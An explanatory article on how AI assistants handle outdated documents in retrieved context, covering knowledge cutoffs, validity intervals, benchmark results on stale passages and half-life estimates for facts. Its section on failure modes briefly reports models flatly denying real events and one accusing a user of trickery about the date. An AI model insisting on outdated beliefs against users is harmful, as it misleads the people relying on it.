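# How AI assistants should handle outdated quotations and documents in retrieved context

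## Dates and authors of the material an assistant reads

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions using text that other people wrote, including web pages, forum posts, company documents and notes from earlier conversations. A description of software may be right when it is written and wrong a year later, and people may no longer hold opinions they once expressed. An assistant therefore has to judge whether what it reads still holds and, when the words are a particular person's, what it can fairly say about that person's views today.

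A statement is *stale*, or outdated, if it was right when its author wrote it but is no longer right at the date the question is about. Age alone does not make a statement stale. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) showed that a single stale document can make a model abandon an answer it gets right without any document.

### How text reaches the model

An assistant uses a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text, to write its answers. The model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 as the cutoff for all four models in the Claude line-up.

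A single cutoff date makes the boundary of a model's knowledge look sharper than it is. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data, while a comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives February 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. One likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data contains less about the last months before the data ends.

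A model's memory is in effect one more source, and its date is hard to establish. Models are unreliable at reporting their own cutoffs. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating where a model's knowledge ends, Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, its developer gave January 2025, and the test found breaks at February 2023 and December 2024. The cutoff can also vary by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) gives the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that it learned the 2022 tax code. The study traced such gaps partly to web crawls that contain material older than the crawl date. A model's knowledge can also extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which treats only the model's release date as a firm limit.

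*Retrieved context* is the text that an assistant's software gives the model for a single request, such as search results, files, quoted posts, saved notes and tool output. Fetching documents and then writing an answer from them is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Many RAG systems choose documents by meaning. The software turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This comparison doesn't take time into account. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a renamed function, where the passages with the old and new names are almost equally similar to the question, so their scores don't show which name is current.

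With web search, Claude first decides from the request whether to search, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. Software then runs the search and returns the results, and Claude may search again before writing an answer with citations. Claude searches for prices, news and products that might have changed, and answers from training when a question draws on established facts or coding concepts. A question about what a particular software library can do doesn't fit clearly into either group.

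An assistant can also read the full text of a page through a companion tool, described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, as well as files that users upload and saved memories. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, memories were on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans in August 2026. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company puts at the start of each conversation, is also dated. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a notice about a suspension of two sister models in June, after the model's own cutoff, and adds that the situation may have changed since.

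### Five dates

In an invented example, a forum user named Dana writes in March 2021 that a software library "doesn't support streaming, and I'd never use it in production". Streaming means delivering output piece by piece while the program is still working, and production means a live service with real users. The library's maintainers add streaming in June 2023. In December 2026, a user asks an assistant whether the library supports streaming and what Dana thinks of the library, and the search returns Dana's 2021 post.

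| Date | What it is | In Dana's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source date | When the author wrote or last revised the passage | March 2021 |
| Event date | When the thing in the text happened | June 2023, for a release note about the arrival of streaming |
| Date of fetching | When software collected the copy that the model reads | December 2026, or earlier if the copy comes from a store of saved pages |
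| Question date | The date for which the answer must be right | December 2026 |
| Validity interval | The period during which the statement holds | For "doesn't support streaming": from the library's first release until June 2023 |

The validity interval settles whether a statement is current. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *NUGGETINDEX*, define it as the time when a fact is true, as distinct from the time when somebody wrote it down, and they count the start as inside the interval and the end as outside. A statement therefore holds exactly when

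start ≤ question date < end.

That condition does not include the source date, which is at best evidence that the statement held on one day in the interval. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that a 2018 document may contain a fact that stays true until 2022, and that a 2023 document may be about 2020.

The date of the question matters as much as anything in the text. American courts deferred to federal agencies under the Chevron doctrine for four decades, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, one of the legal reversals that Ahmed and colleagues cite. A 2020 guide to the doctrine is still correct for a question about the law in 2022, but outdated for a question about the law today. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) separates questions that specify a time ("Who was the President of the USA in 2023?") from those that implicitly refer to the present ("Who is the President of the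 USA?"). A model needs the current date to answer the second kind. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and mobile apps supply the date at the start of every conversation. Those prompts do not apply to the API, so developers who use it have to supply the date themselves.

Software often passes along one date where a reader would want several. *TimelyRAG* (2026) distinguishes *event time*, the period a passage refers to, from *insertion time*, when a version of the document became available. The two can be far apart. In a sample search result from the documentation for Anthropic's search tool, a Wikipedia page with an age stamp of 30 April 2025 supports the answer that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on 30 April 1916. The stamp records when the site was last updated, which may not be when the relevant sentence was last edited. The fetch tool instead returns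 the time of retrieval. Anthropic notes that this tool keeps saved copies, so the content may be older than the live page.

The wording of a passage seldom shows when it was written, because people write about their own present in the present tense. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) deliberately reproduced this in its experiments. The instructions for generating outdated test documents forbade phrases such as "back in" and "previously", which left the date field as the only sign that a document was outdated. Dana's post could likewise pass for one written last week without the "March 2021" above it.

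An old text can still be current. For example, when a new RFC, one of the numbered documents that define how the internet works, is published, it may replace an older one or merely update it. A replaced RFC is the wrong one to cite for today's rules, but one that has only been updated still counts, however old it is. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, included both kinds in a test of whether automatic checkers can spot citations of documents no longer in force.

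Recent pages can also repeat stale facts, and this seems to be common on programming forums. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers it examined were probably already obsolete when first posted. Contributors updated only about a fifth of the obsolete answers. Suppose a 2025 post repeats Dana's remark about streaming. The post has a recent source date, but its claim expired in 2023, so it was wrong from the start. A rule that prefers newer pages would rank it above both Dana's original and the 2023 release note that refutes them.

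### What Dana claimed and what Dana thinks

The two halves of Dana's sentence can go out of date in different ways. "Doesn't support streaming" is a claim anyone can check against the library, and when it stopped being true, the maintainers had every reason to announce the change. "I'd never use it in production" reports her attitude, and release notes don't record when she changes her mind. She may have done so in 2022, told a colleague and never gone back to the forum, so we can't tell from her silence whether she still holds that view.

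An assistant can keep its report of Dana's opinion accurate by using a past-tense verb such as "wrote" and giving the date. "Dana wrote in March 2021 that she would never use it in production" will still be true in 2040, whereas "Dana would never use it in production" may stop being true at a time perhaps only Dana knows.

According to the post, Dana objected and the feature was missing, but it doesn't give the missing feature as her reason. She may have objected to the library's security record, so the feature's arrival doesn't mean she has changed her mind.

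Systems that store facts for later use have to decide how to classify an opinion like this. The design by Zerhoudi and colleagues has separate kinds of record for facts, events, instructions and user preferences, but none for a third party's attitude. The opinion would presumably be stored as a fact about Dana and follow the same expiry rules as a fact about the library, even though evidence that it no longer holds is much less likely to turn up.

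### Four ways the answer can go wrong

A good answer to the user is short: "The library has supported streaming since June 2023. Dana wrote in March 2021 that she would never use it in production, but the search results don't show what she thinks now." An assistant can fail to give this answer in four ways.

An assistant can state an old fact as current, for example by telling a user that a library lacks streaming after it has been added. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) report a real case in *Retrieved but Not Read*. On 8 August 2026, they asked an assistant with web search whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March, but the assistant confirmed the claim and cited an outdated company article. It had searched PayPal's site once and opened none of the 18 results. Across seven model configurations, 6.4% of answers were stale when the model opened no page,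 compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. This is a correlation that harder questions might partly explain, but the team also found that giving the model the right page directly removed many of the errors.

Another mistake is to report Dana's remark as her current view, as in "Dana considers the library unfit for production." The assistant has no evidence of what she thinks now, so the sentence would be unwarranted even if she agreed with it. It also turns a remark about what she would do herself into a verdict on the library. Users are less likely to catch this than a wrong fact, because checking a release note takes a minute, but few people will track down a stranger from a forum to ask.

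An assistant trying to avoid both mistakes may warn about everything. It could warn that Shannon's date of birth may be outdated because the page is more than a year old. Readers who see such a warning under every answer will probably stop reading it, and will then miss it when a software library really has changed. Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 5 to keep caveats brief and mention its cutoff only when relevant, but also to speak up wherever newer information could have superseded its knowledge. Read literally, the second instruction covers most of what the model knows about people, companies and software. The model has to judge which facts deserve a warning.

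A model can also wrongly reject newer evidence because its own knowledge is older. A model that learned about the library mostly from posts like Dana's could dismiss the release note as a mistake. dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a similar case. Google's model, whose training data ran only through 2024, accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he tried to convince it of the date. It accepted the date after it gained access to live information. The software developer Simon Willison noted in April 2026 that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state who was president of the United States, because the model would otherwise deny that Donald Trump held the office.

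Sometimes the model never receives the newer evidence. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, report that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the attack because this time it searched. They blame inconsistent decisions about when to search. The old cutoff explains why the model did not know, but it hardly excuses a flat denial. For that situation, Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 5 to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to somebody from the present day, and neither to confirm nor to deny later events that it cannot check. The instruction fits cases where a user asserts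 something without evidence. If a search has already returned the library's release note, staying neutral would also be a mistake.

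## What an outdated passage does to an answer

A search for Dana's library could return her 2021 post, the 2023 release note or both. A person who read both would rely on the release note, but language models often don't. When an outdated passage is the only one they have, they tend to rely on it. Ouyang and colleagues mostly tested models with both outdated and current passages, and Ahmed and colleagues with outdated passages alone.

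### A benchmark made from Wikipedia edits

To collect thousands of facts with a known old answer and a known new one, Ouyang and colleagues compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. A program lined up two copies of each article and picked out the sentences that differed, which gave about 3.7 million pairs. Many such edits only correct a spelling or replace a pronoun with a name, so the team used simple rules to remove three quarters of the pairs. They trained a small language model on about 2,000 hand-labelled pairs and used it to remove most of the rest, leaving about 134,000 in which a fact seemed to have changed. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model from Meta, then wrote questions about these pairs, each with two conflicting answers, one from each version of the sentence.

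After quality checks, the team had 96,124 questions. One is who currently holds the office of Master of the Horse, which passed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde between the June and July copies. Because software wrote the questions, hardly anybody would ask some of them. For example, the caps and goals listed for Jamaica's football team are correct as of a particular match, and one question is who the opponent was.

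The tests used 10,000 of the questions. Each prompt included the current date, a "last modified" date for every passage, and an instruction to answer as of today or reply "Unsure". A correct answer scored +1, "Unsure" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1, so a model's score is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones.

The team then mixed three kinds of passage. A current passage contained the right answer, an outdated passage came from the older version of the article, and a distracting passage covered a similar topic but didn't contain the answer. The table shows the effect of adding one outdated passage to a prompt that already held one current and two distracting passages, with the most relevant passage first.

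| Model | Score without the outdated passage | Score with it | Wrong answers without it | Wrong answers with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.74 | 66.22 | 4.25% | 14.61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.49 | 49.14 | 4.94% | 19.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.13 | 33.83 | 4.05% | 19.90% |
| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 88.4 | 62.8 | 4.4% | 15.9% |

Prompt length doesn't explain the drop. When the team added a third distracting passage instead of the outdated one, Llama-3.1-70B still scored 88.17.

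The models did far worse when the current passage was missing. With one outdated and one distracting passage, Llama-3.1-70B answered wrongly 83% of the time. With no passages, it answered wrongly only 29% of the time and mostly replied "Unsure". The outdated passage led it to give a wrong answer confidently instead of saying it was unsure. This error is understandable, because the facts changed after the model's training data ended and the outdated passages were at most a few months old. A careful human reader would probably have believed them too.

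The order of the passages also affected scores, and the best order depended on the model. Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.56 with the newest passage first and 54.39 with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.92 with the newest first and 48.29 with the oldest first. GPT-4o varied less, scoring 62.9 with the newest first and 66.8 with the oldest first. Qwen2.5-7B seems to favour the last passage in its context. A developer who sorts results by date therefore needs to retest the order after switching models.

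Ouyang and colleagues also built a search engine over 219,463 current and historical articles. When it ranked pages by their wording alone, a page with the current answer appeared in the top five results for 87% of questions, and an outdated page for 88%. Adding a time decay, which lowers a page's score as the page gets older, reduced the figure for outdated pages to 50%, but also reduced the figure for pages with the current answer to 70%. This is probably because a correct article can go unedited for months, and the decay lowers its score as much as that of an obsolete article of the same age. Two retrieval methods designed for time-sensitive questions removed more outdated passages than the decay did, but also lost more of the current ones.

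*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) criticises this benchmark because almost all its misleading passages are older than the correct one. A model could get full marks by always choosing the newest passage. The benchmark is therefore limited as a test of how models handle a recent page that repeats an old error, such as a 2025 post that copies Dana's remark. This shortcut also makes the drop in scores more surprising, since every prompt showed the dates and asked for an up-to-date answer.

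### Turning a correct answer into a wrong one

The Wikipedia changes came too late for the tested models to have learned them, so those results can't show whether an outdated passage overrides what a model has already learned. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which official guidance or rules changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policies. For example, doctors once routinely recommended vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. Each document in the test was very short, giving a year and, in a sentence, the approach an official source recommended at the time.

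The team first asked each model the questions with no document. The questions it answered correctly form the set E, and the *poisoning rate* is the share of E that it gets wrong after reading the outdated document:

P = (questions in E answered wrongly with the outdated document) ÷ (all questions in E)

If a model answers 60 questions correctly on its own and then gets 18 of them wrong when given an outdated passage, its poisoning rate is 30%. Answers too vague to be judged current also count as wrong.

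In one experiment, the team varied the wording of the prompt for two small models on the medical questions. With a neutral heading that gave only the document's year, the outdated document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more correct answers wrong and corrected none. Without the instruction, calling the document "most current" raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate to 61% but Llama-3.1-8B's only to 34%.

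The rates of 66% and 75% partly measure how well the models followed instructions, since the prompt told them to put the document above what they had learned in training. Developers do give such instructions, often to stop a model from making things up, so the figures are relevant to real products. The rates of 30% and 37% better reflect the effect of an outdated document by itself. Even there, the prompt template included the document's year but no date for the question, so the models had to treat the question as being about the present.

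With the instruction, the damage varied widely by subject:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Larger models were no safer overall, and in medicine they did worse than the small ones. GPT-5.5, a more recent model from OpenAI, was also easily misled in medicine, even though it knew the subject well. It answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without a document, but got 74 of those wrong when given a single outdated one. It did better in law, where 12 of 46 correct answers became wrong, and in software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15). The paper's description of this test doesn't give the wording of the prompt. If the prompt included the instruction to follow the document,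 the medical result should be compared with the 91% in the table and is weaker evidence about neutral prompts.

Telling models to trust documents less would give up most of the benefit of retrieval. When the team replaced each outdated medical document with its current counterpart, every model they tested answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. With the current document, each model also corrected at least 97% of the answers it had got wrong by itself. The models need this help most with recent changes. On medical reversals from years before their training, twelve models scored between 88% and 100%. On recent reversals, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61%, GPT-4o 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 87%. The gap was statistically significant for ten of the twelve models, though the newer questions may also be harder.

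Ahmed and colleagues therefore tried to keep outdated documents away from the model with a re-ranker, a component that reorders search results before the model reads them. Each question had one current and two outdated documents in the collection, and the re-ranker scored them with a fixed formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Similarity measures how close the document is in meaning to the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the text explicitly mentions that something has been replaced and 0 otherwise. In a collection that spans 25 years, a document that is five years newer gains 0.1 points, the same as it would gain from a 0.2 increase in similarity.

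The re-ranker lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when dates were correct. On legal questions, GPT-4o's poisoning rate fell from 70% to 61%. But in all four combinations of model and subject, the model still lost more than half of its correct answers. The benefit nearly disappeared without dates, and the re-ranker never selected the current document when dates were incorrect.

### The same document at two dates

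In the central experiment, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a model can tell when a document stops applying. They selected 50 reversals for which official sources show when the earlier recommendation ended. The Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024, can illustrate the procedure. A model reads a 2015 guide to the doctrine and chooses between the old rule and the current one. It does this under two prompts that are identical except that one sets the question in 2022 and the other in 2025. A model that can tell when the guide stopped applying should choose the old rule for 2022 and the current rule for 2025.

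The team measured this with the *applicability gap*:

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

R(valid) is the share of cases where the model chooses the old answer while the document still applies, and R(superseded) is the share where it does so afterwards. A gap of 1 between them means that the model switches every time. A gap of 0 means that the question date makes no difference overall, because the model either always follows the document or always ignores it.

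Each pair of prompts came in three versions. One contained only the dates, another added a sentence stating when the recommendation stopped applying, and the last gave that information in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
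| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases. Once the prompt stated when the recommendation ended, it switched in all 50. The small models also improved but still missed most of the switches.

The models did poorly with dates alone partly because they lacked information. The date on a 2015 document doesn't show that its advice expired in 2024, so the model can only detect the change if its training data covered it. The team didn't limit the 50 cases to changes covered by the models' training data, which for the Llama models ends in December 2023. When the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to check whether one date comes after another. Finding the end date is harder, and these results suggest that search software, or the people who maintain the documents, should do it before the model starts to write.

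The test format probably also helped the models, because the current answer was always one of the two options. They could pick it without having to remember it, but an assistant that writes its own answer has no options to choose from.

The team also looked for the effect inside the two large models using *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. For pairs of prompts on which the model had switched correctly, they copied the state at the question date from the run in which the document was valid into the run in which it was superseded. This pushed the model back towards the old answer by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a shift of 7.82 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2,500. Copying the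 state around the document's own date instead had little effect on the answer.

This swap took place at the models' first layer, where the internal state contains little more than the date itself, so it was close to editing the prompt. Tracing how the date reaches the point where the model chooses its answer is more informative. In Llama-3.1-70B, three quarters of the effect had arrived by layer 39, and in Qwen2.5-72B, 80% had arrived by layer 63. Much of the early effect came through attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The team chose promising heads using ten cases and tested them on ten others. In those tests, 8 of 10 heads in Qwen2.5-72B and 7 of 15 in Llama-3.1-70B still had a clear effect.

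The same heads were also active when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number passed a threshold, so the large models seem to handle a stated end date with a general ability to compare quantities. This fits their near-perfect scores. The analysis covered at most 20 cases per model, all of which the model had handled correctly, so it is better evidence of how models succeed than of why they fail when they have only the dates.

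### What a model remembers and what it reads

Earlier studies of conflicts between a model's memory and a document seemed to reach opposite results. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2021 that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 that models followed a single contradicting document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the quality of the documents. Longpre's team had replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest still fitted the original answer, while Xie's team used fluent passages with no such clues.

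In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single false sentence placed before the question 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models answered first and then saw the contradicting sentence. In that setting, models also followed the sentence less often when the subject was famous. Telling models to use their own knowledge had a much larger effect, reducing the rate to between 6% and 71% depending on the model.

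The sentences in these tests had never been true, so the results describe how much models defer to documents in general. But they suggest a problem for assistants that search before answering, because these assistants read the outdated page before committing to an answer, which is when the models in Jeripity Venkata's tests deferred most.

A model's memory can also agree with the outdated passage. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and the newer, larger Qwen3-14B four numbered statements from a simulated memory and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones. With one current statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the team replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new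 errors, the model chose the obsolete value.

The updates in this test were fictional, however. The memory first lists Pierre Beaumarchais, correctly, as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and later "corrects" this to Thomas Kyd. The obsolete statement often matched what the models had learned in training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an old statement from the effect of a familiar one. Assistants face the same combination in practice. If a company changes its chief executive after a model's training ends, the old name appears both on the outdated page and in what the model learned in training.

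Walters and colleagues studied how such conflicts develop inside three models. Their prompts stated an athlete's former club as a fact and also included the current Wikipedia page, which named the new club. The team then estimated which club the model favoured at each layer. When Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly, the new club was ahead in some earlier layers, but the former club overtook it in the last layers. In gemma-4-31b, the former club stayed ahead. The page made the new club more likely in every model but didn't suppress the former club enough. The team only observed the models' internal states and didn't intervene to test what caused the reversal.

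Removing outdated passages doesn't guarantee a current answer. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model has learned both the old and the new fact and still gives the old one, even with no document in the prompt. Putting a date at the start of the prompt got the model to give the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. The researchers used the known answers to identify the cases, and their attempt to detect them automatically worked little better than chance. But today's date adds only a few words to a prompt, so a developer can include it with every question without knowing which ones need it.

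### Newer models

Most of these results come from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which both date from 2024. Hu and colleagues tested three more recent models, with reasoning modes turned on, on 144 questions about changing facts. They first gave the models only the documents needed for the answer, then added different kinds of misleading material.

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
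| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the correct documents | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated documents | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and off-target documents | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With republished and fabricated documents as well | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same documents with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated documents lowered these models' share of correct answers by about 6 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for Llama-3.1-70B in the Wikipedia tests. The questions and documents differ too much for an exact comparison, but newer models seem to cope better when the context also includes the current document. Results from Walters and colleagues are consistent with this. Supplying the right page cut gemma-4-31b's endorsements of an athlete's outdated club from 14 in 50 cases to none, though Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, still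 made the mistake in 8 of 49 cases.

The larger losses in the table came from documents that looked recent. Some answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world, and others were old texts that the team had given new dates. The models relied heavily on the dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

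GPT-5.5 lost 74 correct medical answers in a different kind of test from the one that showed this progress. Hu and colleagues always included the correct documents, so the models could compare them with the outdated ones. GPT-5.5 had a single outdated document and could check it only against its own memory. Recent models may have become better at choosing between dated documents without becoming much better at doubting a document that appears alone. An assistant therefore has reason to run a second search before relying on a single old page.

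### Recognising an outdated passage and still using it

A model may label a passage outdated when asked about it and still repeat the passage's claim in an answer. Ouyang et al. and Ahmed et al. both report this, though neither experiment cleanly isolates the effect.

In the Wikipedia tests, Ouyang and colleagues used a separate prompt to show a model the passages and ask whether a proposed answer was current, once for the current answer and once for the outdated one. Llama-3.1-70B rejected both answers to some questions, and it later answered 36% of these questions wrong, compared with 23% of those where it had accepted both. The researchers take this as a sign that spotting outdated information doesn't stop a model from using it. But a model that rejects both answers hasn't told them apart. When Llama-3.1-70B accepted the current answer and rejected the outdated one, it gave a wrong answer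 only 4% of the time.

Ahmed and colleagues showed models one medical recommendation at a time, with its date and the date of the question, and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded. Yet when it answered questions with the same outdated claims in the prompt, it got 35 of 53 wrong. It had answered all 53 correctly without a document, so missing knowledge of the current advice can't explain the errors.

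Llama-3.1-8B also wrongly labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded. Qwen2.5-7B mostly replied "uncertain" about the outdated ones, and then got 36 of 49 of those questions wrong. For both models, the answer prompt included an instruction to follow the document. The label and the answer also came from separate prompts, so the label wasn't in the model's context when it answered. The models may not have taken the document's age into account without being prompted to.

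Hu and colleagues had a model judge every document and discard the bad ones before it answered. On the mix with republished and fabricated documents, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%, but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8% to 19.8%. When the misleading documents were merely outdated, the filter raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score by about four points and made little difference to the other two. Checking documents first seems to help most when a source looks unreliable, and less when it is legitimate but outdated.

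A model can mention a conflict in its answer without resolving it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) studied conversations in which misleading documents built up over several turns. Of the four models in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions most often but also gave dangerous recommendations most often. When a prompt told it to reconcile the evidence first, its acknowledgement rate rose from 51% to 99%, but half of its final recommendations were still dangerous by the study's measure. The automatic judges often disagreed with human raters and exaggerated the danger, so the exact rates are unreliable, but a smaller human check supported the main pattern. The documents were misleading rather than outdated, but an assistant could make the same mistake by warning that a page is old and then recommending what it says.

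Making the model write out the conflict before settling it may work better. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context compliance" for cases in which a model's answer follows retrieved text that contradicts what the model knew. The paper's method has the model give one answer from the context and another from its own knowledge, identify the claim on which they differ, and record how it resolves the difference. This reached 88.0% accuracy on passages with swapped names and 83.2% on logical contradictions, compared with 79.3% and 75.4% for a prompt that only warned about conflicts. These were planted errors, and an outdated claim is harder to catch because it was once true. For Dana's library, the model would first write that the post says there is no streaming and that, as far as it knows, streaming arrived in June 2023. It would then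 have to decide which holds in December 2026.

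## Judging whether an old statement still holds

An assistant that finds Dana's post can decide what to do with it in five steps:

1. Fix the question date. The user asks in the present tense, so the answer must be right for December 2026.
2. Find the source date. Dana wrote in March 2021, so the post is 5.75 years old.
3. Ask how fast this kind of fact changes. Software gains features much more often than countries move their capitals.
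4. Look for an event that ended the statement, such as a release that added streaming.
5. Use the statement, check it further or set it aside.

The assistant can complete the first three steps without searching, and sometimes they are enough. If the user had asked why people avoided the library in 2021, the assistant could use the post without looking for newer information. For a question about today, the assistant can use the third step to decide how thoroughly to search in the fourth.

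### A half-life for facts

A simple model of the third step treats facts like radioactive atoms. It assumes that statements of a given kind have the same chance of expiring every year, however long they have already held. If half of them expire within h years, the chance that one still holds at age a is

P = 2^(−a/h)

and h is the half-life. Suppose that complaints about missing features have a half-life of two years, a figure chosen only for illustration. For Dana's claim about streaming, this gives

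P = 2^(−5.75/2) = 2^(−2.875) ≈ 0.14.

Before searching, the assistant should estimate that the library is about six times as likely to have gained streaming as not. A half-life of five years would raise P to 0.45, and ten years would raise it to 0.67. Both values are too low to justify repeating the claim without checking, so a rough half-life is enough.

A search that finds nothing also changes the estimate. Suppose that a search would find the announcement nine times out of ten if the library had added streaming. By Bayes' rule, the chance that streaming is still missing after an empty search is

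0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.86 × 0.1) ≈ 0.62.

The claim is now more likely true than false, but still too doubtful to state without qualification. If the search would find the announcement only half the time, the probability that the claim is true is about 0.25. One quick search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an old claim still holds.

The formula fails when changes follow a schedule. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, give the example of a statement that the last Summer Olympics were in Athens, which holds for four years. With a half-life of four years, the formula gives 0.51 shortly before the next Games and 0.49 shortly after them, when the right values are 1 and 0. It fails here because it ignores when the statement became true.

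It also fails for facts that never change. If the half-life were 50 years, the date of birth in a 1950 biography of Claude Shannon would have only about a one in three chance of still being right. Such facts need an infinite half-life, which makes P equal to 1 at any age.

Sudden reversals are harder to allow for. The Chevron doctrine stood for four decades, so a lawyer might have given it a half-life of 40 years. By that estimate, a one-year-old guide would have had a 98% chance of being right on the day the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine. The ruling made every existing guide outdated at once, whatever its age, so ten old guides that agree are hardly better evidence of current law than one.

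Finally, the formula assumes that the statement was right when its author wrote it, which is often untrue of forum posts. If only 80% of such posts are right at first, the estimate for Dana's claim falls from 0.14 to 0.11.

### Estimating how often answers change

Zhang and Choi proposed using a model to predict how long a fact will last, a task they called *fact duration prediction*. They added the word "lasting" and two blanks to each fact and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the duration. The training data came from timelines of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and from news sentences that mention a duration, such as a goalkeeper's 12-month contract. On facts drawn from real search queries, 65% of the predictions fell within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average. But the mean error was over eight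 years, so some predictions were far off.

The researchers mainly wanted to correct a model's trust in its own memory. They counted age from the date of the training data and reduced the model's confidence in each answer:

adjusted confidence = confidence × P(duration ≥ age)

The half-life formula is one way to calculate the last term. A predicted distribution is another, and it can also fit facts that usually last about four years.

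They tested this on 322 questions, using systems trained on answers from 2018 and marking them against answers from 2021. By then, 157 of the answers had changed, which implies a half-life of about three years for the set as a whole. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions whose answers depend on time. For a model that answered from memory, the adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.27 to 0.13.

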